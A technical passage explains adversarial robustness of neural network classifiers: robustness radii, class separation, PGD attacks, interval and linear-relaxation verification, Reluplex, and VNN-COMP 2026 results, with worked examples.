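$$\text{distance}(x,z) \le \text{distance}(x,w) + \text{distance}(w,z) \le r + (d-r) = d$$

so z has the same label as x. So does w, since r is at most d. Every input within d − r of w therefore has the label of w, which means that the network is (d − r)-robust at w. Both L0 and L-infinity obey the triangle inequality, so the result holds for both.

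For example, B is 0.18-robust at x, and y is at L-infinity distance 0.1 from x. B must therefore be 0.08-robust at y, and no second check is needed. The true radius at y is 0.0875, so this guarantee is close to the best possible. It also follows that the radii at two inputs can differ by at most the distance between the inputs.

But at distance d from x, the guarantee has shrunk to 0-robustness, which every network has at every input. Under L0 with d = 1, changing a single coordinate is enough to reach that distance. A proof for one photograph therefore gives some information about slightly altered copies of it, but almost never about another photograph of the same object, because the two usually differ by far more than 8/255 in some pixel.

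If a network is d-robust at two inputs with different labels, the inputs must be more than 2d apart. To see why under L-infinity, suppose that two such inputs, a and b, are at most 2d apart. Their midpoint is then within d of both, so it must have both labels, which is impossible.

Under L0, the argument needs a mixed input instead of the midpoint, because the midpoint differs from both a and b in every coordinate where they differ from each other. The mixed input takes half of those coordinates from a and half from b, with one extra from either if their number is odd. If d is a whole number and a and b differ in at most 2d coordinates, the mixed input differs from each of them in at most d, so it would again need two labels.

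Two robust images with different labels must therefore be more than 0.6 apart when d = 0.3, the usual value for MNIST, and more than 16/255 apart when d = 8/255. When d = 5 under L0, they must differ in at least 11 pixels or coordinates, depending on whether L0 distance is measured in pixels or coordinates.

### Real images do not fill the input space

The path in the constant-classifier proof goes through inputs that may never occur in practice. For example, the midpoint between a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a ship is a faint double exposure of both. A developer who wants d-robustness only at real photographs can put the decision boundary among such mixtures, but the separation result requires photographs of different classes to be more than 2d apart.

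Yang and co-authors measured this separation in 2020 for several standard image collections, using the L-infinity distance. They found that the distance between images from different classes was typically more than twice the usual values of d.

Suppose that, in a collection of labelled images, any two with different labels are more than 2d apart. Then a classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest image in the collection is d-robust at every image and labels all of them correctly. If an input z is within d of an image a, any image with a different label from a is more than 2d − d = d away from z. The image nearest to z therefore has the same label as a, and the classifier gives z that label. So the constant-classifier theorem does not rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on such a collection.

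However, training may not find a suitable classifier even when one exists. The one-number classifier of Izza and Marques-Silva is a small example. Its closest training points with different labels are 0.4 and 0.7, so a switch at 0.55 would have made it d-robust at all five training points for every d below 0.15. Training instead put the switch only 0.0054 from 0.7. The classifier still labels all five points correctly, so its accuracy on them does not show how close the boundary is.

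The measurement also covers only the images in the collection. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it, and an ambiguous image may be close to images from two different classes. If a new photograph is far from every image in the collection, the nearest-image classifier has no guaranteed radius there, and its label may be wrong.

The result does not extend to L0 either, because two images can be as far apart as possible under L-infinity and still differ in only one pixel. A claim about changed pixels requires measuring the separation again by counting the pixels that differ.

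### Objections to checking one input at a time

Katz and colleagues raised the drawback that d must be chosen separately for each input. This is less serious if the classes are well separated, because a single d below half the distance between them can then be used for a whole collection of inputs.

Their other objection is that users check individual points in an infinite input space, and the result does not necessarily hold at unchecked points. The transfer result extends it to a small neighbourhood of each checked point, but this barely helps because each neighbourhood is a tiny part of the input space. The constant-classifier theorem also means that the check cannot succeed at all inputs, even with unlimited time. Katz and colleagues suggest testing points from a random distribution meant to represent the inputs, and say that this partly solves the problem. Their alternative definition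 compares the scores of every pair of nearby inputs in a region and allows the label to change, so it avoids the constant-classifier argument.

In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) write that pointwise robustness fails to provide evidence for the robustness of an autonomous system, and they recommend new safety specifications for machine learning. They are right that a proof of d-robustness at one image does not show how a vehicle will behave on the road. Such a proof can still be a small part of a larger safety argument if someone justifies the choice of images and of d.

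Izza and Marques-Silva make the most sweeping criticism. They conclude that existing ways of assessing robustness are unsound, because a theorem shows that every non-constant classifier fails somewhere. In 2023 they called the usual experiments "invariably misguided" and attempts at certification "necessarily futile". They softened these phrases to "invariably inconclusive" and "can be ineffective" in the version published in 2025, but kept the claim that when a verifier competition tests networks at sampled inputs, any result indicating that a network is robust must be incorrect.

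That claim does not follow if the result is about the sampled input. The theorem guarantees only that some input fails, not necessarily the sampled one. In their example, every number from 0.695 to 0.705 gets label 1, so the classifier is 0.005-robust at 0.7 despite the failure at 0.6946. Their criticism is correct for anyone who concludes that a network is robust because it is robust at a hundred images, which is an easy mistake to make when a table of results lists only the names of the networks.

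Their argument against certification also depends on how they read an earlier definition, which calls a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily guarantee that the label is constant within some set around it. They read this as requiring the same d at every input, which is impossible for a non-constant classifier. But the wording also allows the size of the set to vary with the input. A linear classifier then satisfies the definition everywhere except on its decision boundary, because a short formula gives the radius at each input.

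Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply that real inputs follow a distribution. They answer that a distribution estimated from a tiny part of the input space may be wrong, and that it makes unusual inputs unlikely but not impossible. Both points are fair and also apply to the separation measurements. Izza and Marques-Silva also object that restricting inputs to a distribution seems inconsistent with how verifiers treat every point of a neighbourhood as possible. But it is reasonable to take x from real photographs while allowing x' to be any point of the neighbourhood, because a camera produces x and an attacker then alters it in any way that stays within d.

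They also reject a fixed list of inputs, because a developer who knew all future inputs would not need machine learning. This is a good reason not to assume that a test set covers every input the network will receive, but the results on that set can still be correct.

Izza and Marques-Silva used a verifier to search for any two inputs within a given L-infinity distance that get different labels. They tried five image networks. For three of them, the verifier found such a pair at each of the distances 0.1, 0.05 and 0.001, in under two seconds for a digit classifier and under a minute for a traffic-sign classifier. For the other two, which they tested only at 0.1, the search timed out after an hour. The theorem already guarantees that such pairs exist for all five networks, so the experiments mainly show how quickly a verifier can find one. The search allowed any inputs, including ones that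 look nothing like a digit or a traffic sign.

A classifier can also avoid the problem by sometimes refusing to answer, an approach from earlier work that Izza and Marques-Silva mention. Suppose B gave no label at the 2.5% of inputs where it is not 0.01-robust. Any two inputs that still got different labels would then be more than 0.02 apart, by the separation result. A path from one label to the other would have to cross a region where B refuses to answer, or jump over it with a step longer than 0.02. However, an attacker may be able to make the classifier refuse.

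### How many inputs can be d-robust at once

Under the constant-classifier theorem, the failures can be rare. Other results show that they must be common if the data are spread widely enough through a high-dimensional space. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many such spaces almost every point is close to any set that takes up a reasonable share of the volume.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate a theorem of this kind that Shafahi and co-authors proved in 2018. It uses the Euclidean distance. Suppose the inputs of one class follow a probability density on $[0,1]^n$ that never exceeds U, and the classifier gives that class's label to less than half of the volume. Then the probability that a random input of the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example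 within distance ε is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

For example, suppose each of ten classes is spread evenly over its own tenth of the volume, so that U = 10. With ε = 1, the probability is at least 93% for any classifier and any number of coordinates. When spread over every coordinate, however, the same Euclidean distance allows a smaller change in each one as images grow. A distance of 1 can mean a change of about 0.036 in every pixel of a 784-pixel greyscale image, but only about 0.0026, which is less than one grey level, in every coordinate of a 224 by 224 colour image.

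The theorem does not establish how many inputs are d-robust under L0 or under L-infinity with a small d. An adversarial example at Euclidean distance 1 could change one pixel completely from black to white or change every pixel slightly, and the theorem does not determine which.

The size of U is a more serious limit. If a class occupies only a tiny volume, its density must be very high there, and the bound can fall below zero, which makes it uninformative. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report a related result by Pal and co-authors: a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of coordinates. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the classes also have to be far enough apart, much as in the separation argument above.

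Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real images are localised in this way, using photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and computer-generated pictures. For each class, they calculated the volume of a box around the images, aligned with the main directions in which the images vary. They wrote the volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, so a larger λ means a smaller volume per coordinate. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. Even the lower value corresponds to a volume of about $10^{-1067}$. At that value, the 2018 bound is also useless unless the mean squared change per coordinate exceeds about 0.25, a typical change of half the range from black to white. Successful attacks in their experiments needed mean squared changes of around $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$.

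These volumes are rough estimates. Measuring a box in n dimensions requires more than n images, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues turned each of the 300 photographs in a seed class into 100 altered versions. A box around these versions may be much smaller than the region that contains all possible photographs of the same seed. Doubling every side of the box would lower λ by about 0.69, to 0.11 at the lowest resolution and 2.22 at the highest, so the conclusion is more secure for larger images.

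Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 trained networks, covering four architectures, four kinds of training or defence, three collections and four resolutions, and found that larger images were easier to attack. One might expect the opposite if localised data make robustness possible in principle. For one network trained on adversarial examples of the seed photographs, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images fell from $6.67 \times 10^{-4}$ at 64 by 64 pixels to $2.19 \times 10^{-5}$ at 400 by 400, or from about 6.6 grey levels to 1.2 in a typical coordinate. The total Euclidean length of the change rose slightly, from about 2.9 to 3.2, because the larger image has 39 times as many coordinates. Whether attacks became easier therefore depends on how the change is measured. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data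 or the design of the networks.

Another result from 2026 seems at first to point the other way. Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, proves that more coordinates make ReLU networks more robust, but she means robust to random changes. She adds a change of Euclidean length r in a random direction and calculates the probability that the label stays the same. For a fully connected network with two labels and u units, this probability is at least

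$$1 - u\,e^{-a^2 n/(2r^2)}$$

where a is the distance from x to the nearest place where the label changes or a ReLU switches on or off.

Suppose a network has 1,000 units and 784 input coordinates, and a is one fifth of r. Then at least 99.98% of random changes leave the label the same. But if the decision boundary is at distance a from x, an attacker can switch the label with a change only slightly longer than r/5. The network is then not robust at x to every change of length up to r, though someone who tried a thousand random changes would probably not notice. The bound is also useful only when a is large enough, and it falls below zero when a is one tenth of r. A network with many units may have a ReLU that switches very close to most inputs, and Kůrková does not calculate how close.

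Her analysis does give a worst-case guarantee over a shorter distance, *a*. No change shorter than *a* can switch the label, so the network is *d*-robust at *x* under the Euclidean distance for every *d* below *a*. She uses this to reject a conjecture by Szegedy and co-authors that adversarial examples are dense, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. In a ReLU network, almost every input has a small neighbourhood that contains no adversarial examples.

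### Confidence at an input and stability around it

A network's radius at x cannot be determined from its confidence there, which takes almost no time to calculate. For example, multiplying all of B's weights and its constant by 10 raises the score at x from 1.5 to 15, and the probability of label 1 (after the usual conversion of scores to probabilities) from about 82% to 99.99997%. The decision boundary stays where it was, so the radius is still 0.1875.

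Confidence can also be high when the radius is tiny. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that a classifier can have as large a margin and as small a training loss as one likes at an input, while its scores change as steeply as one likes around it. They construct a classifier with two scores. The second is always 0, and the first is

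$$f_1(z) = A - k\,t$$

where t is how far z lies from x in one chosen direction. The number A sets the confidence at x, and k sets how fast the score changes nearby. Nothing links the two.

The theorem is about scores, which can change steeply without switching the label. In this construction, however, the label switches at t = A/k, so a large enough k also makes the radius arbitrarily small. For an input with a single coordinate, x = 0.5, with A = 10 and k = 1,000, the network assigns label 1 a probability of 99.995% at x, but the label switches at 0.51. With k = 25, the probability at x is the same, but the label switches at 0.9. To get a lower bound on the radius from the margin at x, one also needs a limit on how fast the margin can change throughout the neighbourhood.

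This proof shows that such classifiers exist, but not how often training produces them. Asante and colleagues give indirect evidence from practice. They trained networks on adversarial examples made from only some of the training images, and compared ways of choosing those images. One method used the margin at the image. Their own method measured how much the scores changed between the image and an altered version, such as a flipped or cropped copy. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 images in each training step, the network trained with their method labelled 38.5% of the test images correctly under an attack with d = 8/255, against 31.9% for the margin method. Scores from a second point near the image therefore seem to add useful information, although checking two points is far from checking the whole neighbourhood.

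## Checking d-robustness at one input under L-infinity

To check whether a network is d-robust at x, a developer first runs an attack within distance d of x. If the attack finds an input with a different label, the claim is false, and running the network once on that input confirms it. If the attack fails, the developer runs a verifier, which may prove the claim, find an adversarial example that the attack missed, or stop without an answer. The developer records the claim as "disproved", "proved" or "unknown". The attack comes first because it is usually much faster and disproves many false claims.

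Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an entry called SuperSimple that follows this order. It runs an attack, then a basic proof method, and answers "unknown" if neither succeeds. On a set of 200 claims about two image networks, SuperSimple found 33 adversarial examples, as many as the winning program. It proved none of the claims, while the winner proved 127. The set's proposers had already removed the claims that a basic proof method could settle, so the result exaggerates the gap in proofs. Still, a simple attack typically does almost as well as an elaborate one on a standard network, while proofs need much more work.

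Repeating the check in a binary search on d gives lower and upper bounds on the robustness radius. The lower bound L is the largest d for which a verifier has proved robustness, and the upper bound U is the distance from x to the nearest adversarial example found so far. A proof raises L to the d tested, and an adversarial example lowers U to its own distance from x, which may be well below that d. Nine halvings shrink an interval of 0.5 to less than 0.001. If the answer is "unknown", neither bound changes, and the developer can allow more time or try a value closer to L or U. A report of the radius should then give both L and U.

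### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack under L-infinity is projected gradient descent (PGD). Let m be the margin between x's label and its closest rival, which is negative at an adversarial example. The gradient of m gives, for each coordinate, how fast the margin changes when that coordinate changes, and PGD repeatedly moves every coordinate a small step in the direction that lowers the margin:

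$$x^{(k+1)} = \text{clip}\big(x^{(k)} - \eta \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla m(x^{(k)}))\big)$$

Here η is the step size, and "sign" replaces each component of the gradient with −1, 0 or 1. The clip operation is the projection, which moves any coordinate outside the interval from $x_i - d$ to $x_i + d$, or outside the interval from 0 to 1, back to the nearest allowed value. The attack usually starts from a random point in the neighbourhood and restarts many times. To remove easy cases from one set of competition claims, its proposers ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points.

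A small network shows how the starting point can matter. It has two inputs, two ReLUs and one score:

$$s(x) = 0.3 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

The label is 1 if the score is zero or more, and 2 otherwise. At least one of the ReLUs is always zero, and their sum is $|x_1 - x_2|$, so the score is $0.3 - |x_1 - x_2|$. At x = (0.5, 0.5) the score is 0.3 and the label is 1. With d = 0.2, the point (0.7, 0.3) is in the neighbourhood. Its score is −0.1, so its label is 2 and it is an adversarial example.

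A gradient attack that starts at x itself never finds it. Both ReLUs receive 0 there, and common software takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0. The gradient is therefore zero in both coordinates, and the attack stays where it is however many steps it takes. From the random starting point (0.52, 0.47), with steps of 0.05, it succeeds quickly:

| Step | Point | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.52, 0.47) | 0.25 | 1 |
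| 1 | (0.57, 0.42) | 0.15 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.62, 0.37) | 0.05 | 1 |
| 3 | (0.67, 0.32) | −0.05 | 2 |

The last point is at distance 0.18 from x, so the radius is at most 0.18. An attack can give only an upper bound on the radius, and only if it succeeds. In a larger network, the margin can have many local minima, and PGD may converge to one where the margin is positive even though it is negative elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

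### Interval bounds, linear relaxation and branching

A verifier calculates a lower bound on the margin that holds throughout the neighbourhood. If the bound is above zero, the network is d-robust at x. If it isn't, the network may still be d-robust, because the bound may be too loose.

Interval arithmetic gives the easiest bound. Each input coordinate has a lowest and a highest value in the neighbourhood. A weighted sum is lowest when every input with a positive weight takes its lowest value and every input with a negative weight takes its highest, and it is highest in the opposite case. ReLU never decreases when its input rises, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the interval of its output. The calculation proceeds layer by layer, much like an ordinary evaluation with two numbers in place of one.

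In the small network, both inputs range from 0.5 − d to 0.5 + d, so both differences range from −2d to 2d. Each ReLU then lies between 0 and 2d, and the score is at least

$$0.3 - 2d - 2d = 0.3 - 4d$$

This proves robustness for every d below 0.075. For larger d the bound is negative, because interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as if both could reach 2d at the same input, even though one difference is −2d when the other is 2d. Interval bounds discard such connections at every layer, so in deep networks the bounds can become far too wide to prove anything.

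Linear relaxation keeps some of the connections. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Then the output is never above the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at the two ends:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l)$$

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 bounds the ReLU from below. The verifier replaces each ReLU with a suitable line and collects the terms to get a linear function of the original inputs. This function's lowest value over a cube is easy to calculate, as it was for the linear classifiers.

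For the small network, l = −2d and u = 2d, so the upper lines are

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) \le \frac{x_1-x_2}{2} + d \qquad\qquad \text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1) \le \frac{x_2-x_1}{2} + d$$

When the verifier adds them, the terms with $x_1$ and $x_2$ cancel and leave 2d. The score is therefore at least 0.3 − 2d, which proves robustness for every d below 0.15.

Branching reaches the same result using only intervals. The verifier splits the neighbourhood into the part where $x_1 - x_2$ is zero or more and the part where it is zero or less. In either part, one ReLU is always zero and the other lies between 0 and 2d, so the score is again at least 0.3 − 2d. Since the two parts cover the neighbourhood, the network is d-robust at x for every d below 0.15. The point (0.5 + d, 0.5 − d) has a score of exactly 0.3 − 2d, so no method can improve the bound on the score, and the radius is 0.15.

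Linear relaxation happens to be exact here, but usually it isn't. Consider another network with the score

$$t(x) = 0.1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-0.05)$$

As $x_1 - x_2$ rises from 0 to 0.05, the score falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and then it stays at 0.05. The network gives label 1 to every input and is d-robust everywhere for every d. At (0.5, 0.5), however, intervals prove this only up to d = 0.05. Linear relaxation does a little better. Writing z for $x_1 - x_2$, and using the upper line for the ReLU with the minus sign and a lower line with slope 1/2 for the other, the bound is

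$$0.1 - \left(\frac{z}{2} + d\right) + \frac{z - 0.05}{2} = 0.075 - d$$

This proves robustness up to d = 0.075, and no other choice of lines extends the range. Splitting once on the sign of z removes the limit. If z is zero or less, both ReLUs are zero and the score is 0.1. If z is zero or more, ReLU(z) equals z and the other ReLU is at least z − 0.05, so the score is at least 0.05.

Most leading verifiers combine these techniques. They calculate bounds, split where the bounds are too loose, and repeat the calculation in each part. A ReLU whose input interval lies entirely on one side of zero needs no split, since it is linear throughout the neighbourhood. When d is small, most ReLUs need no split, so proofs are faster. A complete verifier keeps splitting until it reaches an answer, which it eventually must, at least in exact arithmetic, because each ReLU has only two linear pieces. An incomplete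 verifier stops after calculating the bounds and sometimes returns "unknown".

### Reluplex and the cost of certainty

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early complete method for networks of practical interest. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities, to handle ReLUs. Each ReLU gets two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The weighted sums become linear equations between these variables, and the neighbourhood becomes a lower and an upper limit for each network input. The last condition is that the network assigns some other label, so a solution of the system is an adversarial example.

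The method is practical because it lets a ReLU's input and output variables be inconsistent for a while and repairs them later, instead of immediately splitting on every ReLU. For the small network with d = 0.2, the search could begin with every ReLU variable at zero and a score of 0.3. To make the score negative, it raises the output of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) to 0.4. The input of that ReLU is still 0, so the search raises it to 0.4 as well, which moves the network's inputs to (0.7, 0.3). The other ReLU now has an input of −0.4 and the correct output of 0, so the search has found the adversarial example without splitting. Reluplex split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also tightened its bounds on the variables during the search, and splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

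Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs (the distance, two angles and two speeds), five possible manoeuvres as labels, and 300 ReLUs. The networks, which take up less than 3 megabytes, were candidates to replace a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes. With a limit of four hours per problem, Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems in at most 93 seconds each, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

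They also checked d-robustness under L-infinity for one of the networks at five arbitrary inputs. The results for three of these inputs show how the difficulty varies:

| d | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | disproved, 135 s | proved, 863 s | proved, 14,560 s |
| 0.075 | disproved, 239 s | proved, 436 s | proved, 4,344 s |
| 0.05 | disproved, 24 s | proved, 99 s | proved, 1,331 s |
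| 0.025 | proved, 609 s | proved, 53 s | proved, 221 s |
| 0.01 | proved, 57 s | proved, 1 s | proved, 6 s |

At point 1 the radius is between 0.025 and 0.05, and at points 3 and 5 it is at least 0.1. The proof at point 5 took six seconds for d = 0.01 and about four hours for d = 0.1.

In the worst case, a verifier has to consider both states of every ReLU. For 300 ReLUs this gives $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Better engineering can avoid this for many networks but probably not for all, because Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but a fast method for always finding one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

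The proof turns a logic puzzle, known as 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true (1) or false (0), and a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three statements to be true. For statements with the values $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, one ReLU is enough to test a clause:

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

The result for a clause is 1 if at least one of its three values is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network adds up the results for all clauses, and further ReLUs exclude inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. The sum reaches the number of clauses (up to a small tolerance) only if the puzzle has a solution. The construction also works for d-robustness. If x is the centre of the input cube and d = 0.5, the neighbourhood is the whole cube. A few more units can then combine the conditions into one score, so that an adversarial example exists exactly when the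 puzzle has a solution.

This explains why proving d-robustness can take much more evidence than disproving it. Running the network once confirms an adversarial example, but no known kind of proof of d-robustness is always comparably short, and a proof by branching may have a huge number of cases.

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) found another gap by comparing the attacker with a developer who is still training the network. Attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-hard, but guaranteeing robustness at training time, even at a single example, is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, which most theorists believe is a higher level of difficulty. The attacker only has to search for one misclassified neighbour, while the developer has to search for weights that give every neighbour the right label, which puts a search over neighbours inside a search over weights. The result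 does not make it harder for a verifier to check a finished network at one input. It also concerns the worst case, so it does not predict how long any particular attack or proof will take.

### What verifiers could check in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2025, eight teams took part, and the main track had 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 there were 13 programs and 24 sets. The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led from the University of Illinois. It runs mostly on a graphics processor (GPU), using linear relaxation, improving the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent, and branching on ReLUs. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came a close second, with PyRAT and NeuralSAT third and fourth. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months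 with an AI coding assistant.

The table gives the share of problems that five of the programs solved in four of the sets. A problem counts as solved if the program proved the claim or found a counterexample.

| Set | Parameters per network | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 49.5% |
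| CORA (small images) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 84.4% | 84.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 68.5% | 59.5% | 16.5% |
| Challenging certified training | not listed | 60 | 63.3% | 55.0% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 18.3% |

The ACAS Xu problems are general safety properties of the same 45 networks that Reluplex analysed. In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove one of these properties for 41 networks, and it timed out on the other four. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 problems within 116 seconds each. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware, but bounds without branching are still not enough, as SuperSimple's 49.5% shows.

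These percentages are weak evidence of how robust the networks are, because they count refutations as well as proofs. Of the 152 problems α,β-CROWN solved in the CORA set, 127 were refutations. The percentages also depend on how the problems were selected. CIFAR-100 excludes claims that were easy to prove, and the certified-training set deliberately includes 18 claims that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

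An experiment behind that last set gives a better idea of ordinary conditions. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on six convolutional networks, all trained to make proofs easier, using 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 claims, 2,994 (about 5%) remained unsettled. For CIFAR-10 with d = 2/255, the unsettled share was 6.6% for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider one, which leaves the wider network's robust accuracy uncertain by up to 14.3 percentage points. With d = 8/255, the share was only about 1.3% for both widths. These were different networks, trained for the larger bound, and they labelled only about 57% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with about 84% for those trained for 2/255. In the same network, a larger neighbourhood is harder to check.

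The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. The competition also included an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, and the claims about it covered changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The two vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their proposers had reduced the number of layers and attention heads because transformers contain several kinds of non-linear function that are harder to bound than ReLU. The claims about the transformers used d = 1/255, or one grey level.

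### Robustness against one attack

If a check stops after the attack, a network can appear robust because the attack is weak. Bastani and colleagues measured this on LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, by comparing the optimisation attack of Szegedy and co-authors with a search of their own. Their search stays within the linear region around x, where no ReLU switches on or off. A linear program, which is a fast kind of optimisation, finds the nearest input in this region with a chosen wrong label. Adding the program's constraints only as needed cut the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

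Three attacks were tested on the same network with a bound of 20 grey levels. The older attack found adversarial examples for 1.32% of the 10,000 test images, and the linear program found them for 7.15%. A single step of 20 levels in the direction of the gradient's signs succeeded on one image (0.01%). The 7.15% is a lower bound on the share of images that have adversarial examples within 20 levels, because the linear program searches only one linear region for each image.

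Bastani and colleagues then continued training the network on adversarial examples from each method, for two rounds, and attacked the results again:

| Network | Correct on unaltered images | Older attack succeeds | Linear program succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on the older attack's examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained on the linear program's examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

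Retraining on the older attack's examples removed a quarter of the failures as measured by that attack, but about 2.5% as measured by the linear program. The network had learned to resist that attack's examples but had become hardly any more robust. Retraining on the linear program's examples reduced the failures found by both methods. This is better evidence of progress, although one of the two methods again supplied the training examples.

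On a larger network for CIFAR-10, the linear program succeeded on 61.5% of the test images, and on 59.6% after retraining. Bastani and colleagues concluded that significant improvement for this network would require new techniques.

Anyone who relies on attacks should therefore use several, including at least one that was not used in training. A more basic test of an attack is whether it finds a network's known adversarial examples. SoundnessBench, a VNN-COMP set designed to catch verifiers that "prove" false claims, contains claims with planted counterexamples that PGD and similar attacks usually miss. It therefore also shows that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. A valid proof is stronger evidence because it covers every point of the neighbourhood.

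### Rounding errors and faulty proofs

The proofs above use exact arithmetic, but computers round nearly every result, which can change the label near the decision boundary. In the small network, the point (0.65, 0.35) has a score of exactly 0, which means label 1. Double-precision binary numbers cannot represent 0.65 or 0.35 exactly, and the calculation in double precision gives about $-5.6 \times 10^{-17}$, which means label 2. So although the exact network is 0.15-robust at (0.5, 0.5), the program that runs it has an apparent counterexample at the edge of the neighbourhood.

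The order of the additions can matter too. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the 1 is lost to rounding, but gives 1 if the subtraction is done first. A GPU splits long sums among many processing units, and some methods of combining the results can add them in a different order from one run to the next. The same network can then produce slightly different scores for the same image, and if two labels are almost tied, the predicted label may change.

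Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded $10^{-6}$. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks increase confidence in the answer but do not guarantee that it is correct. Among current verifiers, PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. A practical precaution with any verifier is to require a margin clearly above zero.

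Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the conditions by up to a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, the point (0.6501, 0.3499) would count as lying within 0.15 of (0.5, 0.5). Its score is −0.0002, so it would count as disproving a claim that another program had correctly proved. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to satisfy the input conditions exactly, and they ran the network themselves with fixed software on an ordinary processor. If the output conditions held only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the program still received its points, but the counterexample did not count against programs that had proved the claim. Ladner and colleagues note that this makes the verdicts reproducible but does not settle which answer is right in such borderline cases.

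Rounding to grey levels can also undo an adversarial example. When Bastani and colleagues used the older attack, they required the wrong label to win by at least 0.15, and even then rounding undid 8.3% of the adversarial examples on the MNIST training images. An attack on stored images should therefore round its result and run the network on the rounded image before reporting success.

Verifiers can also contain programming errors. In the 2026 main track, the organisers counted 955 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Agate's developer attributed its result partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they have no comparable test for a proof. They can detect a false proof only if another program finds a valid counterexample or the answer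 is already known. One set provides known answers by turning 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks, using units inspired by those in the NP-completeness proof. In the longer term, the competition aims to make verifiers write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

### Answers that depend on samples

Some programs avoid the cost of a proof by testing a large number of points in the neighbourhood. If N points, drawn independently and at random, all have the label of x, statistics gives a limit on the share p of the neighbourhood that has a different label. With confidence 1 − β, this share is at most

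$$p \le 1 - \beta^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{N}$$

With 10,000 points, p is at most about 0.07% at 99.9% confidence. This guarantee is weaker than d-robustness because p may still be above zero.

Random sampling can find adversarial examples in two dimensions but fail completely with many coordinates. For the small network with d = 0.2, adversarial examples fill 6.25% of the neighbourhood, so 100 random points would almost certainly include one. Now suppose a classifier gives a 784-pixel image label 1 if its average pixel value is at least 0.4. If every pixel is 0.5, lowering them all by slightly more than 0.1 switches the label, so the classifier is not 0.2-robust at that image. But if each pixel changes by an independent random amount between −0.2 and 0.2, the changes nearly cancel out, and the probability that the average falls below 0.4 is less than $10^{-42}$. PGD would find an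 adversarial example in a few steps, but no feasible number of random samples would reveal one.

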